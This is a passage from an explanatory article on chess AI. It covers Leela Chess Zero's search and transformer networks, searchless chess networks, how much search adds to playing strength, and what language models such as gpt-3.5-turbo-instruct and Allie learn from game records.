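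A move with no visits has no average yet, so AlphaZero set its Q to 0, the value of a draw. In a losing position, where every examined move has a negative average, this makes all the unexamined moves look better than the examined ones. According to Leela Chess Zero's primer on the algorithm, Leela instead starts from the average for the current position and subtracts an amount that depends on the total policy probability of the moves already examined. It subtracts because unexamined moves usually have low probabilities and are therefore probably worse than the examined ones.

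The method also has to supply the graphics processor with many positions at once, but strictly the engine needs the value from one line before it can choose the next. Leela therefore counts a visit before its value arrives and leaves Q unchanged. The higher visit count, N, lowers that line's priority, so the engine usually picks a different one for the same batch.

Leela's developers have also been improving a version of the search that merges positions reached by different move orders. In a plain search tree, each move order leads to a separate node, and the engine has to build up visits to each one. Stockfish handles the same problem with a table of stored positions.

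Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits neural networks better than alpha-beta does. A large network occasionally misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta passes the best value it finds up the tree, so one position rated far too high can decide the move, whereas errors tend to cancel out in an average over thousands of positions. They also reported that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, and questioned the common belief that alpha-beta was inherently better for chess. At that time, alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those using faster handwritten evaluations. Stockfish has since combined alpha-beta with a neural network, NNUE, and has usually finished ahead of Leela, which weakens the argument.

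### Where the rules enter

When the search follows a line such as 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, Leela's code makes each move on an internal board and gives the network the resulting position. The code also detects checkmate, stalemate and the other draws, and scores them exactly without running the network.

The same code removes illegal moves from the policy before they enter the tree. If the network gives Nf3 a probability of 0.32 after 1. e4 e5 and spreads 0.20 over illegal moves, the code divides the remaining probabilities by 0.80, so Nf3 gets 0.40.

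The format of the inputs and outputs includes some knowledge of the rules. The inputs include castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matter only because of particular rules. AlphaZero's policy had 73 outputs for each of the 64 squares: 56 for moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, 8 for knight jumps, and 9 for promotions to a piece other than a queen. These outputs cover every way a piece can move, but they do not specify which piece moves in which way. When Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical, so the method did not depend on this arrangement.

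Predicting how a game will go depends on the consequences of the rules, so the network has to learn them from positions, visit counts and game results. Its inputs don't specify that bishops move diagonally or that the aim is checkmate.

### Leela's volunteers

Volunteers generate Leela's games because it has no data centre of its own to do so. Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* explains that they run a program that downloads the latest network, plays the engine against itself and uploads the games. A server passes the games to the machines that train the next network. By June 2025 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games this way, at about a million a day.

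The first networks were weak. In April 2018, three months after the project began, Leela finished last in the lowest division of TCEC. It drew two of its 28 games and won one, when its opponent crashed. In August it won the division, losing only two of 28 games.

Leela's developers also correct the training data, which AlphaZero's did not. Part of the engine's code, called the rescorer, checks stored positions against Syzygy tablebases, which contain exact results for endgames with few pieces. If White reaches a won endgame but only draws, AlphaZero's method labels all the earlier positions in that game as draws, and the rescorer can correct those labels. It also adjusts the data when a move was an intentional blunder, because the result after such a move is poor evidence about the position before it. The tablebases let Leela learn from something besides its own play, but they contain no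 human judgement, because programs compute them from the rules by working backwards from the ends of games.

### From convolutions to Chessformer

AlphaZero and the early Leela used convolutional networks, which had worked well for images and Go. These networks pass information only between adjacent squares at each step, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1, a distance a bishop can cover in one move. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that the design was arguably less suited to chess than to Go, where the rules concern adjacent points and are the same everywhere on the board. In chess, pawns move in only one direction, and a queen can give checkmate from across the board.

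In a transformer, information can pass between any two squares in a single layer. Leela's first transformer, BT1, appeared in August 2022 and was only about as strong as its best convolutional network, T78. The large gains came later, as the developers adapted attention to chess. Monroe and colleagues call the resulting design Chessformer, and Leela's developers call it BT4. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of BT4, describes a network of 15 layers that represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel.

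Chessformer receives the same information as Leela's stack of 112 grids, but divided by square, so each of the 64 tokens carries 112 numbers. Two of these are constants, 0 and 1, which once helped convolutional networks detect the edge of the board but no longer have a use.

Attention by itself takes no account of where the tokens are, so a transformer needs some way to represent position. Language models mostly need to know how far apart two words are. Distance in that sense is a poor guide on a chessboard, where a1 and h8 lie on one diagonal and a knight's target square is never adjacent to it. Chessformer uses a method called Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), which adds a number b to the ordinary attention score between squares i and j:

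score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + bᵢⱼ

The first part comes from comparing two lists of *d* numbers that the network computes from the contents of the squares. To get the second part, the network compresses the whole position into a short list of numbers, which each head uses to mix learned 64×64 templates (256 in the full-size network) into its own map of biases. The network then takes exponentials of the scores to get attention weights, so adding 2 to a score multiplies that square's weight by e², or about 7.4, relative to the other squares.

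In the earlier example of a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5, the biases favour squares a rook's move away from c1 and the ordinary scores favour important pieces, so the knight rates highly on both. Because the biases depend on the position, the network can weaken links between distant squares when pawns block the board and strengthen them when lines open.

The policy output also works by square. The network computes two lists of numbers for each square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. It scores a move by multiplying the starting square's first list by the destination square's second list. For the knight move from g1 to f3, it multiplies g1's starting list by f3's destination list. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores, plus extra scores for promotions. Castling counts as a king move of two squares.

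### How much the new design adds

To measure what GAB contributes, Monroe and colleagues trained small networks that differed in how they represented position. The absolute encoding adds a learned list of numbers to each square. The relative one adds a fixed bias for each horizontal and vertical displacement between two squares. The networks played one another without search, with 200 games for each pairing:

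| Position encoding | Parameters | Operations per position | Policy accuracy | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 million | 210 million | 56.6% | 0 |
| Relative | 3.67 million | 210 million | 57.5% | 40 |
| GAB | 4.01 million | 228 million | 58.5% | 83 |
| GAB, smaller network | 2.51 million | 131 million | 57.0% | −4 |

A lead of 83 points corresponds to an expected score of about 62%, and each rating has a margin of error of 18 points. The GAB network is about 9% larger than the networks it was compared with, but size can't explain much of the lead, because a smaller GAB network roughly matched the absolute-encoding network while using only two-thirds as many parameters.

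It is less clear how much of the gain depends on biases that change with the position. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, tested an encoding that learns fixed numbers for each pair of squares. It raised policy accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over the absolute encoding, compared with 1.9 for GAB in the later test. The comparison is rough because the networks and training runs differed and the later test did not include this encoding. Leela Chess Zero's report on its transformers attributes more of the gain to the changing biases. It estimates that a fixed bias for each pair of squares made a network play as if it were 50% larger, and that letting the biases depend on the position added another 50% but reduced speed by 10%.

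Monroe and colleagues then put a full-size Chessformer, with 191 million parameters, into the Leela engine and played it against the same engine with a convolutional network of 195 million. Both sides used search and had equal time. Each match had 2,000 games:

| Base time per game | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 8 seconds | 846 | 931 | 223 | 112 |
| about 16 seconds | 806 | 1,008 | 186 | 111 |
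| about 32 seconds | 779 | 1,031 | 190 | 105 |

The margin of error is 7 points in each match. A gain of more than 100 Elo is very large for a top engine, and quadrupling the time hardly reduced it. Even the longest games were very fast by tournament standards, but Leela also won several TCEC events with Chessformer networks. Monroe and colleagues added the matches after conceding that their original claims about engine strength "were not justified", according to a statement reproduced by Jung (2026) in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*.

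The matches compare two finished networks, so Chessformer's design may not account for the whole gain. The convolutional network is the same size as T78, which dates from December 2021, and needs the same amount of computation. If it is T78, its training ended more than two years before Leela played the games used to train Chessformer, so some of the gain may come from better data.

### Learning from stored games

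The published Chessformer learned from existing games instead of playing itself from a random start. This avoided generating new games, which takes by far the most computation in the AlphaZero loop because each position requires hundreds of network evaluations. Monroe and colleagues used games from a self-play run of April 2024, in which an earlier transformer with 100 million parameters had searched 600 nodes for every move. They kept only the games played after that network had stopped improving. The new network learned to predict the stored visit counts and game results, the same kinds of target as in AlphaZero's loss, but it never trained on its own games.

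The new network nevertheless became stronger than the one that generated its games. It was nearly twice as large, and it was trained to copy the choices of a network combined with search, which are better than the network's choices alone. In early experiments, networks trained on games from convolutional networks and from transformers ended up almost equally strong. Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the player generating the games matters far more than the type of network it uses.

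There are enough stored games to train a large network without repeating many positions. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each, or about 100 billion positions. Their largest network trained on about 15 billion samples from this set, so it saw most positions once or not at all, and it showed no sign of memorising them.

Returning to self-play with the new design has so far not produced a stronger network. An April 2026 update from Leela's developers, which Jung (2026) reposted in *Lc0 Status Update*, describes several attempts to return BT4 to self-play, including resetting and retraining parts of it, but all of them only regained its previous strength. Training had also suffered interruptions since January, when a storage server went offline during a data-centre move. Meanwhile, users had begun testing a successor, BT5. Rebel and lucario6607 (2025) discuss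 its network file in *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*. The file name suggests the same dimensions as BT4 and includes "rpe", a common abbreviation for relative position encoding, so the developers appear to have changed how the network represents position again.

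## How strong is a chess network without search?

A chess network without search is several hundred Elo points weaker than the same network inside an engine, but it can still beat very strong human players at blitz. The two differ only in whether they search a tree of future positions, so comparing them shows how much search contributes. Playing without search is also the closest an engine's network comes to how a language model plays when it answers immediately.

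AlphaZero and Leela can play without search by choosing the move their policy rates highest, but their developers built them to search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks from the start to play without it, and most current work on searchless chess builds on their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

### Training on Stockfish's judgements

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from Lichess and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single machine 24 years.

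A formula from Lichess turned Stockfish's centipawn scores into win percentages:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

A level position becomes 50%, an advantage of one pawn 59%, and an advantage of five pawns 86%. Any forced mate counts as 100%. The researchers split the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin, much as a language model predicts the next token. The input is a FEN line, padded to a fixed length, plus one token for the move.

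Code lists the legal moves and runs the network once on each, which takes 29 runs after 1. e4 e5. The agent plays the move with the highest predicted win percentage.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2299 in a tournament among the agents. Its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, reached 2711, so the network would be expected to score about 9% against it. Networks with 9 million and 136 million parameters reached 2025 and 2259, so increasing the size helped, but by less each time. Ruoss and colleagues left open whether still larger networks would close the gap with Stockfish.

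A small network trained to predict the value of every move was 492 points stronger than one trained on the same games to predict only Stockfish's best move. Much of this lead came from having more data, since each position supplies about 30 move values but only one best move. When both networks had 40 million examples, the lead shrank to 252 points.

The main version of the network can't distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and it doesn't need to. Its training included no illegal moves, so its outputs for them are meaningless. When the researchers let it choose from all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, it picked a legal one in 0.5% of ordinary test positions. The version trained to predict Stockfish's best move did so in 99.5%.

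Memorisation can't explain the results, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions in one test had appeared in training. But the networks did depend on familiar kinds of position. The smallest network had a Lichess rating of 2054 against bots in ordinary chess and 1539 in Fischer random chess. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the ratings are only roughly comparable.

### Looking one move ahead

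Running a network on every legal move is a very short search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe the method of Ruoss and colleagues as a value lookup one half-move deep. The description fits Leela even better when it plays by value alone, because code makes each legal move on a board and the network evaluates the resulting position. The main network of Ruoss and colleagues receives only the current position and the proposed move, so it has to infer the resulting position.

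Playing by policy takes a single run of the network. Monroe and colleagues compared both methods, using the Chessformer and the convolutional network from their engine matches, which they call Leela-CF and Leela-CNN. They set the 270-million-parameter network's rating at its published value of 2299:

| Network | Chooses by | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
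| Leela-CF | value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | value | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela-CNN | policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela-CNN | value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

The margins of error are 36 to 40 points. Leela-CF's policy beat the 270-million-parameter network by 75 points with less than a fiftieth of the computation. The two differ in training data as well as design, so the table doesn't show how much of the lead comes from each.

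Using the value output to score the position after each legal move added 92 points to Leela-CF and 72 to Leela-CNN, but took about 20 times the computation. It helps because the value output sometimes gives a high score to a winning move that the policy ranks too low. Miłosz and colleagues show a puzzle in which a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. They give results for the released Leela network, which matches Leela-CF in dimensions and puzzle accuracy. Its value output scores the position after the sacrifice at 100% and the alternatives at 62% or less, but its policy ranks the sacrifice third.

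### One agent rated 2895 and 2299

The 270-million-parameter network earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans only, and 2299 in 228 games almost entirely against bots. Ruoss and colleagues used the lower rating to anchor their tournament scale. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because a 596-point gap on a single scale would mean the higher-rated player was expected to score 97% against the lower-rated one, and here both are the same network.

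Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference but do not measure how much each contributes. One is that few humans on Lichess play bots, so few games connect the two pools of players.

Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network has trouble finishing games. Its training data scored every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so it can't tell a mate in three from a mate in five and may switch plans from one move to the next. The researchers therefore had the agent play Stockfish's choice among the network's top five moves whenever the network and Stockfish both rated all five above 99%. Other code checked for draws by repetition, which can't be detected from a FEN line. The agent therefore had some help from search, though only in games it was already winning.

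The third reason is that bots punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players who reviewed the games found that in most of the losses to bots, a single blunder decided the game. In one game, the agent's bishop took a pawn on h3, and White replied by pushing a pawn from g3 to g4. This blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for White's queen, which captured the bishop on the next move. Searching three half-moves past the bishop's capture of the pawn would have revealed this.

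Ruoss and colleagues call their network's play against humans grandmaster level, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* uses the same term for Leela's BT4 network without search. Miłosz and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't support the term and prefer "master". The ratings used to support it come from online blitz or from games between engines, and online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength. No one has tested these networks at classical time controls, which give each player hours.

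The only reported games against a human outside Lichess are five that BT4 won against a player rated above 2100. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 76% per game and, if there are no draws, would win all five about a quarter of the time. BT4 could therefore have won these games while being well below grandmaster strength. Blitz also favours the network, because a human would play better with more time and the network, which needs only a fraction of a second per move, would not. This evidence doesn't show that a grandmaster would win a classical match, which hasn't been tested.

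### Puzzle accuracy and playing strength

Puzzles are an easy way to test a network because they have known solutions and need no opponent. Lichess rates their difficulty by how often people solve them. Ruoss and colleagues give a network credit only if it finds every move of a solution.

Within one family of networks, puzzle accuracy and playing strength can rise together. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes, which solved 88.9%, 94.5% and 95.4% of the puzzles, and the networks that solved more also had higher ratings. Puzzle accuracy is a less reliable guide to strength when comparing networks that were trained differently. In the same tests, a Leela network called T82 solved only 88.6% by policy, but its tournament rating was 2292, almost the same as that of the 270-million-parameter network.

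Miłosz and colleagues tested the relationship by training the released Leela network further. That network had learned to imitate a search, so they let it play itself without one and rewarded it for good results. To keep it from settling on a few moves, one version added this penalty for each position:

D = Σ P_old(move) × ln( P_old(move) / P_new(move) )

Here P_old is the original policy and P_new is the policy in training. If the original policy gave a move 30% and the new policy gives it 1%, that move adds 0.3 × ln 30, or about 1.02, to the penalty. Cutting the new probability to 0.1% raises this to 1.71. The penalty therefore helps keep the new policy from giving a very low probability to any move that was likely under the original.

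After 2,000 training steps, the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. Its rating rose by only 12 points, with a margin of error of 8. A version with a different penalty, which encouraged the network to spread probability over all legal moves, also solved 94.9% of the puzzles but showed no gain in strength.

As a control, the researchers trained the original network for the same number of steps on puzzle solutions alone, leaving out the test puzzles. The results differed sharply:

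| Network | All puzzles | Puzzles rated 2400 or more | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Trained by self-play, with the penalty above | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Trained on puzzles alone | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The puzzle-trained network won 169 games against the original, drew 101 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this poor result to training on positions selected for the network rather than positions it reached in its own games. They did not test that explanation separately, but it is plausible because a puzzle always has a strong move, often a sacrifice, and most positions in a game do not. A player who looks for such a move everywhere will give away pieces.

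An even more extreme version, with a very strong penalty that favoured spreading probability across moves, still solved 83.1% of a 10,000-puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original, which put it 576 rating points lower. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, Leela-CNN's policy solved about the same share of that set but was rated only 278 points below Leela-CF. Puzzle accuracy measures tactical skill, but playing a whole game also requires handling positions that contain no tactic.

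Self-play training mostly corrected near misses. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the original network chose the wrong move, its policy ranked the solution second. Self-play training fixed none of the positions where the original network gave the solution a probability below 5%, probably because the network tried those moves too rarely to learn that they won.

### How much search adds

The lack of search matters most when a win takes many moves. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Leela network on forced mates of different lengths. It solved 99.9% of mates in one and 98.8% of mates in two, but only 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. The rate falls partly because longer mates require more correct moves in a row. Each move may also depend on replies far ahead.

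For playing strength, the best evidence comes from testing one network with and without search on the same scale. Ruoss and colleagues did this for AlphaZero and T82, allowing 400 simulations per move:

| Network | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations | Gain over policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | 566 |

A lead of 566 points corresponds to an expected score of 96%. Search adds less over value alone, 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for T82, because looking at each move in turn already provides some of the benefit of search. T82's versions also played bots on Lichess, where search added 396 points over policy, but each version played only about 40 games. A search of 400 simulations therefore seems to add about 400 to 700 points.

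Search can also make better use of the same time. In timings by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela took about 0.12 seconds per move whether it used only its value estimates or searched with 400 simulations. Their code evaluated the legal moves one at a time, while Leela's search sends positions to the processor in batches.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how the gain grows with more search. Braun trained a network of 6.3 million parameters from a random start, using the AlphaZero method on eight graphics cards for two and a half days, and then played it against Stockfish 13 limited to fixed numbers of nodes:

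| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations added about half of the total gain of 1,593 points, and each tenfold increase after that added less. These ratings use a published calibration of Stockfish 13, so they aren't comparable with those of AlphaZero and T82. They are also less exact at the weaker settings. Braun tested each setting against two opponents and used the result closer to 50%. Using the other result at both settings would make the gain from the first 100 simulations 611 points instead of 798.

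A better network can reach similar strength with much less search. Braun also trained a network with 470,000 parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the original, on the original's stored self-play data. With 100,000 simulations per move, the smaller network reached 2873, slightly below the 2925 that the original reached with 1,000.

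## What can a model learn about chess from game records alone?

A model trained only to continue game records can learn where the pieces stand, nearly all the rules, and what people of a given strength tend to play. Under some conditions it can also outplay the people whose games it learned from. It can do all this without hand-coded rules, engine evaluations, or self-play.

### Predicting the next move

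A game-record model gives a probability to each possible next move, given the moves so far. For a game with moves m₁, m₂ and so on, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σ ln p(mᵢ | m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives Nf3 a probability of 60% after 1. e4 e5 and Nf3 was the move played, that move adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51, to the loss. At 5%, it would add 3.00. The target here is the move a person played, good or bad, whereas the similar policy term in AlphaZero's loss uses the outcome of a search.

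Suppose 70 of 100 players in some position take a pawn and lose, while 30 find the winning move. The model's average training loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives the two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%. A model that gave the winning move 99% would play the position far better, but its average training loss would be 3.23. Training therefore teaches the model how often people blunder as well as how often they play well.

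To predict moves accurately, the model has to keep track of the pieces, because the text doesn't state where they are. In these three openings, only White's second move differs:

| Moves so far | White's knights | "Nd2" as White's next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. d4 d5 2. e3 Nf6 | b1 and g1 | Legal, because only the b1 knight can reach d2 |
| 1. d4 d5 2. Nf3 Nf6 | b1 and f3 | Ambiguous, so a record would have "Nbd2" or "Nfd2" |
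| 1. d4 d5 2. Nc3 Nf6 | c3 and g1 | Impossible, because neither knight can reach d2 |

A model that gave "Nd2" the same probability in all three cases would have a higher loss than one that distinguished them. Later in a game, the move that determines which case applies may be 30 moves back, with several captures in between.

### How many games it takes to track the pieces

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained the game-record model Learning Chess Blindfolded on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games, starting from random parameters. They encoded each square in a UCI move as one token, so g1f3 became g1 followed by f3. The vocabulary had 77 tokens.

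This notation let the researchers test the model on a particular piece without training a separate probe. They gave the model the moves of a game, added a starting square such as f1, and checked whether its most probable next token was a square the piece on f1 could legally move to. In SAN the prompt would have been "B", which could mean either bishop. The test used 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 half-moves into games outside the model's training data, and left out pawn moves.

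| Training games | Legal, for the piece that moved in the game | Legal, for another piece that could move | Same square as in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

Picking a legal destination square at random would match the move played 19.6% of the time. The legal-move rates somewhat overstate the model's ability, since the researchers always supplied a starting square with a piece that could move, which a model playing a game has to find itself.

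The kinds of error changed with more data. After 15,000 games, 168 of the roughly 260 errors in the first column were moves that the piece could never make, such as a bishop moving like a rook. After 200,000 games there was one such error. Illegal moves through another piece fell more slowly, from 48 to 10, and moves that left the king in check fell from 40 to 12. The rules against these two errors depend on several pieces, so the model has to work out more of the board to follow them.

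Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version with piece letters added to a random 15% of the moves. They could then give it an ordinary game followed by "N" and check which square it named for a knight. After training on 200,000 games, the model's top answer was always the square of a suitable piece when the letter matched the type of piece that moved next in the game. For other types, this was true 99.6% of the time. The model had therefore learned where the pieces were more reliably than how they could move.

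The models needed a game's early moves to predict legal moves most reliably. Limiting attention to the last 50 tokens, or 25 half-moves, lowered the legal-move rate from 92.9% to 86.0% for the model trained on 50,000 games, but only from 97.7% to 95.8% for the one trained on 200,000.

### gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that continues a text instead of answering in a chat. Slatton (2023) soon reported that it played chess at around 1800 Elo and beat Stockfish at a setting rated 1700. Slatton had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play even at 1000 Elo.

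In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave the model a prompt that imitated the start of a PGN file, with a header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800, followed by the moves so far. The model then supplied the next move as the most natural continuation.

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, made the most thorough measurements, using Stockfish settings with estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000. The ratings in this table count any game with illegal output as a loss:

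| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with illegal output | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | text completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | text completion | 52 | 98% | not estimated |
| gpt-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | not estimated |

Acher's overall estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was 1750, give or take 50, because some of its games used a higher temperature, which weakened it. Temperature controls how often the software picks a move other than the most probable one. The rating was 1742 at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, and 1519 at 0.8. Changing the names, ratings and event in the header made almost no difference. These ratings all depend on rough estimates of how strong the weakened versions of Stockfish are, so they don't translate directly into a human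 rating.

The 16% figure overstates how often the model broke the rules. In 49 of the 70 games with illegal output, it wrote "1-0", the notation for a White win, instead of a move. It was nearly always playing Black in a lost position, and Acher considers whether this amounts to resigning. But Acher's header had already given the result as 1-0, so the model may have been completing the record to match. Most of the other failures were unfinished promotions or the start of a written comment. Only about six games contained a move that broke the rules, such as moving a pinned piece.

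Memorised openings can't explain this. Acher started 73 further games with ten random moves, and the model produced an illegal move in only two of them.

Carlini found two signs that the model was continuing a game record rather than looking for the best move. After 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, a joke opening that exposes White's king, it replied 2... Ke7, which is just as bad. People who play this opening are seldom serious, and their opponents often copy it. Carlini also gave the model puzzle positions in which the real game was replaced by a legal but absurd sequence of moves that led to the same board. The model solved only about half as many puzzles as it did with the real games. Carlini suggests that the strange moves may have implied weak players, whose next move would also be weak, or that they may have made the model lose track of the board. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

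### Why were the chat models worse?

Acher called the results the "first solid evidence that training for chat makes GPT worse" at a well-defined task. The evidence is weaker than that because the models also differed in other ways. The chat models received each move as a separate message, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how the models' training data compared. The older text-davinci-003 also completed text but could hardly finish a game, so the absence of chat training was not enough to make a model play well.

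In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight played several models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was competitive. The openly available models did badly with or without extra training to follow instructions. Dataconomy (2024) mentions both 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 among the failures, and Rauno, in a forum discussion of the results, notes that other model families showed no gap comparable to the one between OpenAI's completion and chat models. Chat training therefore can't explain why the open models were weak.

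In a follow-up that Willison (2024) summarises, Dynomight changed the prompt and got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play much better, almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One of the most effective changes was to include three examples of positions with valid answers. At least part of GPT-4o's weakness therefore came from the format of the prompt and not from missing knowledge of chess.

The role of training data is less certain. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included games between players rated above 1800, but it has not disclosed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's training data. A similar collection of games would explain why that model beat the open ones, but this is a guess. GPT-4's poor results in 2023 show that training on such games was not enough when the prompt was unsuitable. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* reports that chat models have since reached estimated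 ratings above 2000, so chat training does not rule out good chess.

### Outplaying the people in the data

Edwin Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a game-record model can sometimes play better than the people it learned from, even though its loss rewards copying them. They trained three models with 50 million parameters each on Lichess games from ten months of 2023, limiting the players' ratings to 1000, 1300 or 1500, one limit for each model. The models learned from PGN text one character at a time, using code developed from Adam Karvonen's earlier game-record model.

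Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated on Lichess using bots that imitate human players. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that limit. At a temperature of 1, where the software picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, no model exceeded the rating limit of the players it was trained on.

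The explanation is a kind of majority vote. If *k* players contribute equally to the data, a perfectly trained model learns the average of their move probabilities:

p(move) = (p₁(move) + p₂(move) + … + pₖ(move)) / k

A model that picks moves in proportion to this average can't outperform the best of the players, because its expected result is the average of theirs. A low temperature changes this. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

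Suppose three players reach a position where only one move is good. Each player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes a different mistake from the other two. A model that learns the average of their play gives the good move a 40% probability and each mistake 20%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the good move to 57%. At 0.1 it rises to 99.7%, so the model nearly always plays a move that each player missed 60% of the time.

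The method fails when players make the same mistake. If all three players chose the same bad move 60% of the time, a model at a temperature of 0.1 would choose it 98% of the time and play the position worse than any of them. Edwin Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model gained nothing because its players' errors didn't differ enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a 1500 player's own errors may be less random.

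In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500, as the explanation predicts. But this compares only three collections of games, and it covers mainly openings and endgames because most middlegame positions occur only once. The proofs also assume that every player has a known set of move probabilities for every position. In practice, the model has to combine what different players did in similar positions.

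The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the weakest model, the researchers compared each move it played at the low temperature with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Avoiding a few blunders helps a lot at this level, but a low temperature only helps the model choose among moves that people already play fairly often. The paper offers no evidence that the method can find ideas the players could not.

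gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's better results at temperature 0 fit the same explanation, although Acher's experiment did not test it.

### Predicting what people will play

Some researchers want a model that plays like a person of a given strength, mistakes included. The best-known models of this kind are the Maia networks, which date from 2020. Each of the first nine learned from the games of players in one rating band. Like Leela, they took the board as input, not a list of moves.

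*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Yiming Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) treats the task as language modelling instead. Its model, Allie, has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million Lichess blitz games played in 2022. Each of the 1,968 possible UCI moves is one token, and each game's sequence begins with the time control and both players' ratings. The model represents a rating by mixing two learned lists of numbers, one for 500 and one for 3000, so a rating of 1500 is 60% of the first and 40% of the second. This lets it learn from players of every strength at once and then play at whatever rating the user sets.

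Allie also predicts how long the player will think, t, and the result of the game, v. Its loss for each move is

−ln p(move) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

where t̂ and v̂ are its predictions. Its parameters did not start from random values: the researchers took most of them from a version of GPT-2 trained on ordinary text. Allie's most probable move was legal in 100% of the test positions from human games, to one decimal place, and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves.

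The usual measure of human-likeness is how often a model's most probable move is the one the person played. Monroe and colleagues compared published models on Allie's test set of 884,049 blitz positions, which leaves out the first ten half-moves of each game and anything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds:

| Model | What it receives | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | current board | 51.6% |
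| Maia-2 | current board | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) | the game as PGN text | 53.7% |
| Allie | the game as a list of moves | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | the game as a list of moves | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | current board and seven earlier ones | 57.1% |

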